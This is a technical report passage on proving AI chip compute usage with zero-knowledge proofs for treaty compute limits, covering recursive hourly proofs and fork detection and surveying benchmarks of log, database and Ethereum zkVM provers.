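Suppose the operator may use at most 99 units of compute in a month and must send a proof every hour. It uses 30 units in the first hour, 25 in the second, 40 in the third and 10 in the fourth. The state after each hour consists of the hour's number, the total used so far and the root of a Merkle tree with one slot for each hour of the month. At the start, the total is zero and all slots are empty.

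The circuit for hour h performs these checks:

1. The proof for hour h − 1 is valid, or h is 1 and the state is the starting state.
2. The chips' signatures on the new records are valid, and every chip on the roster has a record for every minute.
3. The new tree is the old one with the root of this hour's records in slot h.
4. The new total equals the old total plus the new counters, and is below 100.

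The first check makes this an induction. Krishnan and colleagues describe the same structure for a zkVM in which each step verifies the previous step's proof. In the first step, the prover supplies a dummy proof, which the circuit accepts only with the starting state.

For the third check, Krishnan and colleagues explain how to prove that only one entry of a Merkle tree changed. The prover hashes the old entry up to the old root and the new entry up to the new root, using the same neighboring hashes both times. If any other entry had changed, one of those neighboring hashes would have changed too. A month has at most 744 hours, so a tree with 1,024 slots is large enough, and the check takes about 20 hashes.

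The circuit should output the hour, the old and new tree roots, and a commitment to each total, made with random padding. The verifier sees everything the circuit outputs, so it could follow a training run from hour to hour if the totals appeared as plain numbers.

The reference fleet writes 6 million records an hour. The operator would prove batches of chips in parallel, join those proofs in a tree and add the result to the chain as a single step, so only one step an hour has to wait for the previous one. Hourly proofs require the chips to sign every hour instead of at midnight, because a proof can only check signatures that already exist. With both precompiles, this raises the work per record from 375 cycles to about 3,500. At Jolt's fastest published rate of 10 million cycles a second, proving an hour of records would take 35 minutes, before any combining. A daily proof needs about a ninth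 of the work, but the verifier may learn of a violation almost a day later.

The table shows the example over four hours. In the last column, the operator resets some chips during hour 2 and has them sign a second version of that hour with only 5 units.

| Hour | Total on the reported log | Total on the forked log |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 55 | 35 |
| 3 | 95 | 75 |
| 4 | 105, so no valid proof | 85 |

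The operator cannot produce a proof for hour 4 of the reported log. The verifier sees only that the proof is late, which would also happen if the prover had crashed, so the rules need a deadline after which a missing proof counts as a violation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a similar use of proofs for training runs, where a compute threshold must hold throughout the run.

The operator can't leave out hour 2 either, because the circuit for hour 3 needs a valid proof for hour 2, and going straight from hour 1 to hour 3 fails the first check. Submitting hour 2 with no records fails the second check, which requires a signed record from every chip for every minute. If the rules instead allow for crashed chips by counting missing minutes at full speed, an empty hour would raise the total by the most computation the fleet could have done in that hour.

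The verifier detects the forked log by storing the last root it accepted and checking that the next proof starts from it. Recursion alone would not detect the fork, because both versions have valid proofs from start to finish. Once the verifier has accepted hour 2 with a total of 55, it rejects any proof for hour 3 that starts from the other version, because the old root is wrong. The operator could still show the reported log to one verifier and the forked log to another. The two verifiers would discover this by comparing their 32-byte roots for any hour after the first.

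This comparison would be automatic if the verifiers jointly signed each hour's root and the next hour's circuit checked that signature. This would add one signature to the 100,000 from the chips. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use a similar safeguard for training records, in which an auditor signs the end of a hash chain before anyone reveals which entries the audit will cover. Once the auditor has signed, the operator can no longer prepare a second history.

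A verifier that receives and checks every hourly proof can compare each proof's old root and old total commitment with the values it accepted an hour earlier, so it doesn't need recursion from one hour to the next. Recursion helps a treaty partner that joins late or loses its connection, because the partner can then check one file of about 200 kilobytes instead of up to 744 files totaling about 150 megabytes. The partner still has to get the current root from someone it trusts, or it might be checking a proof about a fork of the log.

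| Situation | Method | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| A day's log from many chips | Segments split by chip, joined in a tree | Recursion adds hashing and a complex verifier circuit |
| A limit that runs over weeks or months | One recursive step per hour or day, on top of the tree | Verifiers must compare roots to detect forks |
| Small, identical steps from one chip or rack | Folding with Nova or a successor | Sequential, and the established schemes do not resist quantum computers |
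| An occasional question about a few chips, on a machine with little memory | *Scribe* or *Hobbit* | Too slow for the whole fleet |
| A long zkVM program without recursion | Streaming version of Jolt | Still in development |

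## Measured proofs over logs, sensor data and databases

The time estimates so far combine hash benchmarks, signature benchmarks and instruction counts. We can check them against results from several research groups that have proved statements over logs and databases. The measured rates range from 0.2 records a second to, by one company's account, more than a million, while the reference fleet writes 1,667 records a second. Most of this spread comes from differences in the statement being proved and in how the prover commits to the data, and much less comes from the hardware.

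### Network traffic logs

The closest experiment concerns internet providers, which might want to show a regulator that they treat all websites equally, without handing over their traffic logs. *Towards Verifiable Network Telemetry without Special Purpose Hardware* (An, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) simulated four routers on one machine. Each router logged who exchanged traffic with whom and how much, in the common NetFlow format, and published a hash of its log every five seconds.

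The provider then made two kinds of proof with the zkVM RISC Zero. An aggregation proof shows that it merged the routers' records correctly into one committed log. A query proof shows that a result computed from the merged log is correct, such as the sum of one column over all records with a given source and destination. A chip operator needs to prove almost the same thing. The main difference is that An and colleagues assume the routers log honestly and publish their own hashes, so their proofs contain no signature checks.

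On a server with a 16-core processor and 64 gigabytes of memory, the aggregation proof for 3,000 records took about 87 minutes, a rate of 0.6 records a second. The query proof took about 16 minutes, a rate of 3 records a second. Verification took 3 milliseconds. At the aggregation rate, the reference fleet would need about 2,900 such servers to keep up, roughly one for every 34 chips.

Updating a Merkle tree inside the zkVM took most of the time. The program handles the records one by one, and each needs its own path through the tree. That takes 12 hashes per record, or about 35,000 in total. A chip operator that builds its tree once from a finished day of records needs only two hashes per record. An and colleagues point out that a specialized StarkWare prover has reached 600,000 hashes a second on a MacBook. At that rate, 35,000 hashes would take 0.06 seconds.

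This result is far slower than the earlier zkVM estimate, which implies about 27,000 records a second for Jolt with precompiles for hashing and signatures. If each of the 35,000 hashes took 4,000 cycles in software, the whole run came to about 140 million cycles, and the server proved them nearly 400 times more slowly than the published rate for Jolt on a MacBook's graphics processor. The rest of the gap, a factor of more than 100, comes from the number of cycles per record. The estimate could therefore still hold, but only with a fast prover and a program that uses few cycles per record, and An and colleagues had neither.

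Their proof is 256 bytes long at every log size, but the public output that comes with it grows by about 59 bytes per record. For the reference fleet, that would be 8.5 gigabytes a day, twice the size of the log. A chip operator's program should output only the result and a few commitments, which would take less space and reveal less.

### Sensor readings and business records

Operators of power grids and water systems face a similar problem when a regulator wants to know whether they checked their sensors for signs of an attack. *zkSTAR* (Ramanan, Yamana and colleagues, 2025) lets a utility prove that it ran the check correctly on its private readings. At each time step, a small neural network predicts the readings, and a statistical test raises an alarm if the accumulated errors are too large.

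On a virtual machine with 16 processor cores, a proof covering sixteen time steps took 73 to 78 seconds, or about 0.2 time steps a second, and used about 55 gigabytes of memory. The proof is about 40 kilobytes, but the prover also needs a proving key, a file of about 16 gigabytes that describes the circuit. Each step involves a neural network and several matrix multiplications, so this rate is weak evidence of how fast a proof that adds up counters would run.

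A proof of a single time step took 69 to 82 seconds, about as long as a proof that batched sixteen. Ramanan and colleagues suggest that this is because the proof system, Halo2, pads its tables to fixed sizes. The regulator links the batches by checking that the state hash at the end of one proof matches the one at the start of the next. This is the same method as comparing hourly roots, and it needs no recursion.

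Kiesel and Heiss (2025), in *Confidentiality-Preserving Verifiable Business Processes through Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, found a similar effect in RISC Zero. Their program computes a product's carbon footprint from its manufacturing steps. For each step, it multiplies a resource amount by an emission factor and adds the result to a total. The table gives their results on an 8-core Apple M3 with 16 GB of memory.

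| Method | 1 step | 30 steps | Proof size for 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One proof for all steps | 6.3 seconds | 6.9 seconds | 0.24 megabytes |
| One proof per step, each checking the previous one | 6.6 seconds | 212 seconds | 7.3 megabytes |
| One proof per step, with a final proof that checks them all | 6.7 seconds | 464 seconds | 14.35 megabytes |

A single proof handled 4 records a second, but nearly all of its 6.9 seconds was fixed overhead, so a larger batch would have a much higher rate. Making a separate proof for each record multiplied the time by at least 31, which is another reason to make each batch as large as memory allows. File size was also a problem, because the workflow software that passed the proofs along limits messages to 4 megabytes, and the slowest method exceeded that limit after eight steps.

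None of these experiments checks that a trusted device produced the data. *Emission Impossible* (Man, Jaffer and colleagues, 2025) includes that check in a design that lets data centers prove how much carbon each customer's usage emits. An electricity meter signs its reading, the manufacturer signs the meter's key, and a certificate authority signs the manufacturer's key. The proof covers the whole chain of signatures and reveals only the authority's key and the final claim. A chip operator could use the same structure to hide which chips it owns.

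Man and colleagues give no timings, and their example has one meter reading and one customer. They warn that putting many readings into one circuit quickly runs into scalability limits, and they plan to split the proof into smaller ones.

*zkSAS* (Purbasha, Alom and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar approach to companies that assign radio channels under government rules. The system commits to the full list of assignments because a company could otherwise prove that one list is valid and give its customers another. Proving time grows with the number of users, while verification time stays nearly constant.

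### Sums and filters over committed columns

Database provers are much faster because they work on whole columns of a table. Suppose each usage record also contains a job number, and the operator wants to prove how much compute job 7 used. The prover adds three columns: a flag f that says whether the row counts, a helper value h, and a running sum s. The table below shows these columns with the counters c, using the field of 97 elements from earlier.

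| Job j | Counter c | Flag f | Helper h | Running sum s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 9 | 5 | 0 | 48 | 3 |
| 7 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 7 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

Every row must satisfy three equations:

f · (7 − j) = 0

f + h · (7 − j) = 1

s = previous s + f · c

If the row belongs to job 7, 7 − j is zero, so the second equation forces the flag to be 1. For example, the operator cannot leave out the third record by setting its flag to 0, because no helper value h satisfies 0 + h · 0 = 1. If the row belongs to another job, the first equation forces the flag to be 0, and the prover supplies the helper value that makes the second equation true. In the second row, 7 − 9 is −2, so the helper value is 48, because 48 · (−2) = −96, which equals 1 modulo 97.

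Filtering by range, such as selecting all records between two given minutes, also needs range checks. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VerfGraph*, split each number into bytes and look up every byte in a table, so a 16-bit counter needs two lookups instead of 16 equations, one for each bit. They still identify range checks as a major bottleneck in queries with many comparisons.

This approach beats a zkVM mainly because the prover never has to prove that it computed the commitment's hashes correctly. The prover computes many hashes to commit to the columns before any question arrives, and the verifier keeps the commitment. To answer a question, the prover opens the columns at a few random points, and the verifier checks the hashes for those points itself, as in the four-record example. In An and colleagues' system, the hashes that tie the query to the log are part of the program, so the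 zkVM has to prove every one.

The rest of the advantage comes from leaving out the virtual processor, as any dedicated circuit does. A zkVM runs about 40 cycles per record, whereas the column method needs only the three equations above, plus lookups for any range checks.

Database provers also avoid much of the inflexibility of a dedicated circuit. Ma and colleagues build the circuit for each query from a small set of standard parts, such as filters, counts and sorting. Preparing the circuit took at most 1.2 seconds at their largest scale. A regulator could therefore change a rule by changing the query. Auditors would still have to check the parts and the software that connects them, but only once.

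### Database provers at up to a million rows

VerfGraph proves the results of queries on graph databases, which store links such as "person A knows person B" as rows in a table. Ma and colleagues tested nine queries on data from a standard benchmark that imitates a social network. On a server with 24 virtual processor cores, proofs over 240,000 rows took between 1.27 and 9.88 seconds, or 24,000 to 189,000 rows a second. The slowest query searches for shortest paths and then counts results. The prover used 1.1 to 7.4 gigabytes of memory, and committing to the columns beforehand took at most 0.6 seconds.

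The proofs are zero-knowledge, with about 100 bits of security. Each is 530 to 760 kilobytes and takes under 30 milliseconds to verify. VerfGraph also hides how many rows match a filter by padding its intermediate tables with dummy rows to a fixed size. A chip operator would want this because the number of records from a training run shows how large the run was.

Ma and colleagues compared VerfGraph with an earlier system, ZKGraph, and measured the effects of better equations and a faster proof system separately. ZKGraph took 240 seconds to prove one query over 240,000 rows. The new equations reduced this to 130 seconds on the same elliptic-curve proof system, less than a twofold speedup. Switching to the hash-based system Plonky3 then reduced the time to 4.1 seconds, a further speedup of about 32 times.

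Namboothiry, Shirzad and colleagues (2026) built TruthTable, which proves the results of queries written in SQL, the standard database language. It supports 17 of the 22 queries in TPC-H, a standard benchmark of business questions. With a million rows, the average proof took 55 seconds, or about 18,000 rows a second. The proofs average 24 kilobytes and take 32 milliseconds to check. Many TPC-H queries combine several tables, so a plain sum over one table should take less time than the average. Namboothiry and colleagues describe the proofs as succinct, but succinct proofs do not necessarily hide the data.

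The company Space and Time reports the highest rates. According to *Proof of SQL*, the documentation of its open-source prover, queries over more than a million rows take less than a second, but the company's *ZK-Proven SQL Queries* gives less than three seconds for million-row tables, using GPUs. TechBriefly's *Space and Time achieves sub second speeds with its ZK processor* (2025) attributes much of the speed to NVIDIA GPUs and to the company's own software for using them.

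Even the more conservative figure works out to more than 330,000 rows a second. The company reported both figures itself, without saying how complicated the queries were. The product is mainly used to prove facts about blockchain records, which are usually public, so an operator would have to check that the proofs keep a private log hidden.

### Comparing the rates

The table lists the results in order of the number of records. A dash means that no figure is available.

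| Source and statement | Machine | Records | Proving time | Memory | Proof size | Records a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramanan and colleagues, attack detection | 16 virtual cores | 16 | 73–78 seconds | 55 GB | 40 KB | 0.2 |
| Kiesel and Heiss, carbon total in one proof | 8-core Apple M3 | 30 | 6.9 seconds | – | 240 KB | 4 |
| An and colleagues, merging traffic logs | 16 cores | 3,000 | 87 minutes | – | 256 bytes, plus output | 0.6 |
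| An and colleagues, sum with a filter | 16 cores | 3,000 | 16 minutes | – | 256 bytes, plus output | 3 |
| Ma and colleagues, graph queries | 24 virtual cores | 240,000 | 1.3–9.9 seconds | 1.1–7.4 GB | 530–760 KB | 24,000–189,000 |
| Namboothiry and colleagues, SQL queries | – | 1 million | 55 seconds on average | – | 24 KB | 18,000 |
| Space and Time, SQL queries | GPUs | 1 million | Under 3 seconds | – | – | Over 330,000 |

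The largest table with both a specific size and a reported proving time has about a million rows, which the reference fleet writes in ten minutes. A full day of logs is 144 times larger. IPTF's *Space and Time*, a profile of the company's product on an Ethereum website, mentions tables with hundreds of millions of rows, which would cover more than a day, but this describes the product's capacity and is not a timed result. The largest experiment on logs used 3,000 records, which the fleet writes in less than two seconds.

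### The gap to 144 million records a day

For sums and filters, the operator could close the gap with a few machines running in parallel. In VerfGraph, doubling the number of rows roughly doubled proving time and memory. A day of the fleet's records is 600 times as large as the biggest VerfGraph table, so one server would take 13 to 99 minutes to prove it in 600 pieces, each covering about 167 chips. Each piece would need no more memory than that table did. At TruthTable's average rate, proving a day of records would take 2.2 hours.

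The log splits by chip, so the operator might not need recursion to combine the proofs. A verifier could check 600 VerfGraph proofs in 10 to 17 seconds, although they would total 330 to 470 megabytes. Each proof would output a commitment to its subtotal, and one more small proof would show that the subtotals sum to less than the limit.

These figures exclude the work of proving that the data came from the chips. In all of the database systems, the prover commits to the columns itself, and the verifier starts from that commitment. That suits a company whose customers want consistent answers from one database. A chip operator must also prove that the columns contain what the chips signed, which adds the 144 million hashes and at least 100,000 signature checks a day.

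This part is manageable too. Proving the hashes takes under ten minutes with BinarySpartan, and proving the signatures takes about ten hours with Miden, work the operator can spread over several machines. But the fastest hash provers and the fastest table provers commit to data in different ways. To use both, the operator would also have to prove that the two commitments contain the same counters, and none of these experiments measures how long that takes.

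The operator could avoid that extra proof by proving everything in one system. Plonky3, which VerfGraph runs on, can prove hashes as well as tables. At the rate it reached for BLAKE3 on four threads of a desktop processor, 144 million hashes would take 3.8 hours. SHA-256 might take longer, but one machine, or at most a few, would still keep up with the fleet. The operator would then have to write a circuit that reads the counters out of the signed hash chains and passes them directly to the query. The methods for this exist, but none of these experiments combined them, even for a million records.

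## What the Ethereum proving benchmarks show

The experiments on logs and databases each proved a fixed set of data, but a chip log keeps growing, so the operator also needs to know whether a prover can keep up. The best evidence comes from Ethereum, a blockchain that adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds. Each validator currently checks a block by rerunning all its transactions. The Ethereum Foundation, a nonprofit that funds the network's development, wants validators to check a short proof instead, so someone must prove each block before the next one arrives. The blocks are public, so other teams can repeat a test, and Ethproofs (2025), the Foundation's tracking site, publishes the proving times of competing zkVMs.

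Checking a block is also similar to checking a log. In *Benchmarking zkVMs for Ethereum* (Hagopian, 2025), the prover receives the block and the account data it needs. The program must show that this data belongs under a Merkle root the verifier already has, check signatures, and update balances.

The reference fleet writes 20,000 records in 12 seconds. Checking them takes the equivalent of 7.5 million cycles with daily signatures and precompiles for both SHA-256 and the signature scheme. The Block's *Succinct introduces zkVM ‘SP1 Hypercube,’ claims real-time Ethereum proving* reports over 600 million cycles for one Ethereum block, about eighty times as many. Even with all the cryptography in ordinary software, checking the fleet's records would take 135 million cycles, less than a quarter of a block. A prover that keeps up with Ethereum should have plenty of capacity for the fleet, provided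 that a cycle takes about as long to prove for a log as for a block.

### The definition of real time

Gold (2025), in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #1*, set out the Foundation's definition of real-time proving:

| Requirement | Limit |
|---|---|
| Delay | 10 seconds or less for at least 99% of blocks |
| Hardware price | $100,000 |
| Power | 10 kilowatts |
| Security | 128 bits, or 100 in the first months |
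| Proof size | 300 KiB, with no secret setup |
| Code | Fully open source |

The 10 seconds are what remains of the 12-second interval after allowing about 1.5 seconds for data to cross the network. The Foundation limits price and power because it wants some people to be able to prove blocks at home, as a safeguard against censorship, and most houses have a supply of at least 10 kilowatts.

A chip operator has a data center and can wait hours for a proof, so throughput matters much more to it than delay. The best measure of throughput is GPU-seconds per block, which is the average proving time multiplied by the number of GPUs.

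The teams have not always used the Foundation's threshold. In January 2026, Sun announced in *Proving Ethereum in Real Time with OpenVM 2.0* that OpenVM had met the Foundation's performance targets, although it needed up to 11.8 seconds to prove 99% of blocks. That is within the 12-second interval between blocks but over the Foundation's 10-second limit.

### The record from May 2025 to October 2026

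Succinct, the company behind SP1, announced the first result close to real time in May 2025. In its own test on 10,000 blocks, a new version called SP1 Hypercube proved 93% of them in under 12 seconds each. The Block reports that the test used 200 RTX 4090 gaming cards, while Succinct's *SP1 Hypercube* says that a cluster able to prove more than 90% of blocks in real time needs about 160 and costs $300,000 to $400,000. The test probably used 200 cards, and 160 is probably an estimate of how many would have been enough, since Succinct's *SP1 Hypercube Is Now Live on Mainnet* also measures later progress from a baseline of 200.

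Six months later, 16 newer RTX 5090 cards were enough, according to Succinct's *SP1 Hypercube Achieves Real Time Proving with 16 GPUs*. Aligned Layer's *The year of zkVM real-time proving* reports results from the same autumn for two competitors, Pico Prism and ZisK. After that, test clusters usually had 16 cards. The cards are rated at 575 watts each, so 16 of them draw 9.2 kilowatts. 马铃薯's *你的钱包真的在验证以太坊吗* puts their price at about $100,000, including two host machines. Such a cluster therefore just fits both of the Foundation's limits.

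Most of the 2026 results come from Axiom, the company behind OpenVM. *Faster Real-Time Proving with OpenVM 2.0 Beta* (Sun, 2026) describes the beta that Axiom released in April, and *Releasing OpenVM 2.0 to Production* (Sun, 2026) describes the finished version, released in July. Less than three weeks later, *Proving Ethereum in Real Time on 4 GPUs* (Sun, 2026) presented a preview of the next version. In October, ZKsync reported that its prover Airbender Prime needs only one workstation card (EconoTimes, *Celestia Posts 3.07 Tb/s Fibre Result as ZKsync Tests Ethereum Proving*). In the table, a dash marks a missing figure.

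| Date | System | GPUs | Blocks tested | Share of blocks in time | Average time | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | SP1 Hypercube | 160–200 RTX 4090 | 10,000 | 93% under 12 s | 10.3 s | $300,000–400,000 for the cluster |
| October 2025 | Pico Prism | 64 RTX 5090 | – | 99.6% in real time | 6.9 s | – |
| November 2025 | ZisK | 24 RTX 5090 | – | 99.74% under 12 s | 6.56 s | – |
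| November 2025 | SP1 Hypercube | 16 RTX 5090 | 954 | 99.7% under 12 s, 95.4% under 10 s | – | – |
| January 2026 | OpenVM 2.0, first release | 16 RTX 5090 | 1,000 | 99% within 11.8 s | – | – |
| April 2026 | OpenVM 2.0 Beta | 16 RTX 5090 | 7,200 | 99% within 7.9 s | 4.7 s | About $0.01 a block |
| May 2026 | Pico Prism 2.0 | 16 RTX 5090 | 1,000 | 99.9% under 12 s | 6.1 s | About $100,000 for the cluster |
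| July 2026 | OpenVM 2.0 | 8 RTX 5090 | – | 99% within 9.8 s | 5.4 s | – |
| July 2026 | OpenVM 2.1 Preview | 4 RTX 5090 | 7,200 | 99% within 9.7 s | 5.0 s | – |
| October 2026 | Airbender Prime | 1 RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | 7,200 | 99% within 10 s, all under 12 s | – | – |

The larger tests cover 7,200 blocks because that is exactly one day of Ethereum. Proving a block took about 2,000 GPU-seconds in May 2025 and 20 with OpenVM 2.1 Preview fourteen months later. Newer cards account for part of the improvement, but the later tests also had harder blocks because Ethereum raised its limit on the work in a block during that period. Airbender Prime took less than 12 GPU-seconds for every block on a single card.

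Using more GPUs shortens the delay but increases total GPU time. OpenVM 2.1 Preview takes 5.0 seconds per block on 4 GPUs and 2.4 seconds on 16, which raises the total from 20 to 38 GPU-seconds. An operator with hours to spare can reduce GPU time by giving each GPU its own batch of chips and combining the proofs at the end.

The reported costs are harder to use. One review reports that the lowest cost of a proof on Ethproofs fell during 2025 from $1.69 to under a cent, a reduction of at least 169-fold, but it also reports a 15-fold reduction in costs. Aligned Layer gives an average of 3.54 cents for early December. That fits the 45-fold reduction reported in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2* (Kadianakis, 2025), so the figure under a cent probably describes the cheapest provers. Ethproofs concluded that its cost figures relied on outdated cloud prices and assumptions nobody could check. It decided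 to apply one fixed hourly price for an RTX 5090 to every team and to report energy per proof.

The OpenVM figure of a cent per block also depends on whether idle GPU time is included. In live operation on Ethproofs, the beta averaged 4.4 seconds per block on 16 GPUs, or 70 GPU-seconds, so a cent per block implies a price of about 50 cents per GPU-hour. The cluster then waits 7.6 seconds for the next block, and charging for that time would raise the cost to 2.7 cents. A log prover can avoid the waiting, because records can queue until a GPU is free.

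### Cycles per second per GPU

The log estimates are in cycles, and only some teams report their speed in cycles per second. Sun uses CoreMark, a standard test program for small embedded processors. CoreMark works on lists, matrices and checksums and contains no cryptography. The figure for SP1 Hypercube comes from dividing The Block's 600 million cycles by the average time of 10.3 seconds.

| System | Program | GPUs | Cycles a second | Cycles a second per GPU |
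|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP1 Hypercube, May 2025 | Ethereum blocks | 160–200 RTX 4090 | 58 million | 0.3–0.4 million |
| Airbender, June 2025 | – | 1 H100 | 8.5 million | 8.5 million |
| OpenVM 2.0, January 2026 | CoreMark | 16 RTX 5090 | 139 million | 8.7 million |
| OpenVM 2.0 Beta, April 2026 | CoreMark | 1 RTX 5090 | 19.4 million | 19.4 million |
| OpenVM 2.0 Beta, April 2026 | CoreMark | 64 RTX 5090 | 964 million | 15.1 million |

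To keep up with the reference fleet, a prover must prove 625,000 cycles a second with both precompiles, or 11.2 million if everything runs in software. At 19.4 million cycles a second, one RTX 5090 would prove a day of records in 46 minutes with the precompiles and in 14 hours without them.

Those times could be too short if the OpenVM rate leaves out the work of merging proofs. ZKsync reported that the 2025 version of Airbender ran at 21.8 million cycles a second for the first layer of proofs, but 8.5 million from start to finish. If merging slowed OpenVM by the same proportion, the times would rise to 2 hours and 36 hours, and the software version would need a second card.

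The block results are a rough check on the CoreMark rate. If current blocks also take about 600 million cycles, the April version of OpenVM proved them at 8 million cycles a second per GPU, about half its CoreMark rate on 64 GPUs. On the same assumption, OpenVM 2.1 Preview reaches 30 million. The number of cycles in a block varies with the program that checks it, so both rates could be off by a factor of two or more.

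Cycles also differ greatly in how long they take to prove. Oshitani measured this on four RTX 4090s for the Ethereum software company Nethermind in *Measuring Per-Opcode Proving Time*. For each of Ethereum's basic operations, Oshitani built four to seven blocks that were identical except for how often they used that operation. For addition, one block had no additions and others had three, five and ten. The increase in proving time from block to block shows how much time the operation itself adds.

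For any one operation, doubling the cycles roughly doubled the proving time. Across operations, SP1's proving time per cycle ranged from 63 nanoseconds for removing a number from the stack to 930 nanoseconds for adding two points on an elliptic curve, equivalent to about 4 million and 270,000 cycles a second per GPU, respectively. Oshitani suggests that this variation comes from operations with their own circuits, such as precompiles. The variation probably also explains part of the difference between SP1's low rate on blocks and the much higher rates on CoreMark.

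The software version of the log check consists of ordinary instructions, so the CoreMark rate should fit it fairly well. The fit is less certain for the precompile version, because 335 of its 375 cycles per record represent work inside precompiles. If each of those cycles took fifteen times as long to prove as an ordinary one, one RTX 5090 would need about ten and a half hours to prove a day of records instead of 46 minutes, which is still fast enough to keep up.

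### Differences between proving blocks and proving logs

A zkVM that is fast on Ethereum blocks may be slow at hashing an AI chip's usage log, because Ethereum mainly uses Keccak while chips commonly use SHA-256. In Oshitani's tests, RISC Zero took about 12 times as long as SP1 on Keccak but about a tenth as long on SHA-256, probably because each has a precompile that the other lacks.

OpenVM has extensions for both hash functions, so it is a safer choice in this respect. Signatures need the same check, because Ethereum users sign with the elliptic curve secp256k1, and a precompile written only for that curve would not help with chips that use P-256. General improvements to a zkVM also speed up some workloads more than others. According to Succinct, Hypercube was four times faster than its predecessor on computation-heavy programs but only twice as fast on Ethereum blocks, which rely heavily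 on precompiles.

OpenVM 2.0 can also check proofs from custom circuits inside a zkVM program. The earlier design that splits the log check between custom circuits and a zkVM requires this. Sun reports that checking proofs this way adds about one second for a single proof and under 300 milliseconds per proof for a batch of 32. If the operator split the fleet into 32 groups of chips, checking their proofs would add less than ten seconds to the daily run.

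Nearly all the results reviewed here come from the teams that built the provers. *The Hunt*, an analysis of slow blocks, notes that even the times on Ethproofs are self-reported. The teams' software is open to inspection, though, and Ethproofs says outsiders can reproduce every prover it lists. Tests can also leave out part of the job. Succinct's May 2025 times, for example, exclude fetching the account data and its Merkle paths. The equivalent step for a chip operator, reading and sorting 4 gigabytes of records a day, is a small job.

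Live operation is a harder test than a chosen set of old blocks. Pico Prism 2.0 reportedly proved 99.9% of blocks in under 12 seconds in its developer's own test, while the older version then in daily operation on Ethproofs managed 91.73%. Because the versions differ, the gap doesn't measure the effect of live conditions alone.

EconoTimes' *Ethereum Sepolia Trial Produces Block Proofs in 6 to 7 Seconds* describes an October 2026 trial by a Foundation engineer on Sepolia, one of Ethereum's test networks. The trial splits 16 RTX 5090s between two versions of the block-checking program, both running in OpenVM. By late October it had produced more than 36,000 proofs, which is about two and a half days of continuous work if each half of the cluster proves every block. The trial shows that the prover can maintain its speed when run outside the company that wrote it, but the run is short compared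 with a treaty that lasts for years.

Provers have been in use longer on rollups, which are separate networks that process transactions and post the results to Ethereum. Sun says OpenVM has proved the transactions of one rollup, Scroll, since April 2025. Rollups can collect many blocks before making a proof, so their deadlines are closer to those of a daily log.

Even reliable provers go offline sometimes. Ethproofs planned to admit provers to its top group if they were online at least 90% of the time. If one of them misses an Ethereum block, another can prove it, but a chip operator has to go back and prove every missed batch itself. At 90% availability, the operator therefore needs at least 11% more capacity than the average load requires.

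Ethereum also doesn't depend on these proofs yet. *EIP-8025* (von Daniels, 2026) proposed adding them to a future upgrade as an option. A validator that didn't receive enough valid proofs in time would run the transactions itself, and the engineer behind the Sepolia trial likewise advises validators to keep running transactions themselves. A regulator never sees the log, so it cannot repeat the calculation if a proof is late or a bug lets the operator forge one.

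The fastest results don't meet the Foundation's final security target. OpenVM 2.0 and its 2.1 Preview both have 100 bits of provable security, and Sun recommends against using the preview in production. The July production release is therefore the better OpenVM benchmark for planning. It needs 8 GPUs and 43 GPU-seconds per block. The Foundation cautions that speeds may change as teams adjust their systems to meet the security and proof-size requirements.

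The Ethereum benchmarks don't measure how fast a zkVM runs when it must also hide its input, because everything in an Ethereum block is public. Some zkVMs, unlike Jolt, need an outer proof to hide the data. OpenVM's wrapper, which takes 8.1 seconds on one RTX 5090, gives a rough idea of the extra time. A similar step once a day would add little to the total, but the operator would have to confirm that the wrapper hides the usage logs.

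### Slow blocks and the more regular load of a log

Worst-case proving times matter for Ethereum as well as averages, because anyone can pay to put transactions in a block. Ethereum measures work in a unit called gas. It assigns each operation an amount of gas and limits a block to 60 million. These amounts reflect the work for an ordinary processor, so some operations use little gas but take a long time to prove. Someone who fills a block with them could delay or prevent its proof.

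According to Hagopian, the Foundation's engineers look for such cases by building test blocks that use all their gas on one operation, such as a hash or a modular multiplication, and running them on several combinations of zkVM and block-checking program. They don't use simple test programs such as Fibonacci calculators, because those exercise few of the operations that matter on Ethereum. A test program for a log should likewise contain the real hashes, signatures and record format.

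The Ethereum Foundation's *Repricings for block proving (Part 2)* (2026) compares proving speeds with the 7.5 million gas per second needed to prove 60 million gas in 8 seconds. If a block of modular multiplications uses 30 million gas and takes 15 seconds to prove, the rate is only 2 million gas per second. That is 3.75 times too slow, so either the zkVM must prove the operation faster or Ethereum must charge more gas for it.

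Some test blocks could not be proved at all. The Ethereum Foundation's *Repricings for block proving (Part 1)* (2025) lists built-in zkVM limits on the number of cycles, memory and input size. A program that exceeds one of them fails however much hardware the prover has. The Foundation found many of these failures by running the programs without proving them, which is much faster. In May 2026, von Daniels still thought an attacker could craft a block that takes minutes to prove.

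Some blocks are slow to prove even without an attacker. *The Hunt* identified 228 ordinary blocks that took unusually long to prove for the gas they used, judged against the same team's other proofs that day. It then compared each with another block that the same team had proved and that used nearly the same amount of gas. The slow blocks typically took two to four times as long. They used a larger share of their gas on elliptic-curve operations and modular arithmetic, which are hard to prove.

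A usage log varies much less than Ethereum blocks do. Every chip writes 1,440 records a day in the same format, and the program does nearly the same work for each record, whether the chip was busy or idle. No outsider can add records that are slow to prove. With OpenVM 2.1 Preview on 4 GPUs, the slowest 1% of Ethereum blocks took at least 9.7 seconds to prove, nearly twice the average of 5.0. An Ethereum prover needs enough hardware for those blocks, while a log prover can plan for its average load plus a margin for outages.

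The operator still has to test the chips that need the most cycles. A chip that signs with P-384 needs more cycles than one that uses P-256, and a chip that crashes often may need extra steps for its missing minutes. A batch with many such chips could exceed the zkVM's cycle limit even if the average batch is well below it. The operator can check in advance by running the program, without generating a proof, on a batch of only the most demanding chips, and reduce the batch size if it exceeds the limit. Reducing the batch size is easier than splitting an Ethereum block, which can't be done after the fact without changing how the network checks it.

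Deadlines matter more if the verifier wants hourly proofs. With both precompiles and hourly signatures, proving an hour of the fleet's records takes about 21 billion cycles, or 18 minutes on one RTX 5090 at OpenVM's CoreMark rate. That leaves 42 minutes for merging the proofs and recovering from a failure. If the precompiles are several times slower than the estimate assumes, the operator needs a few more cards to meet the deadline.

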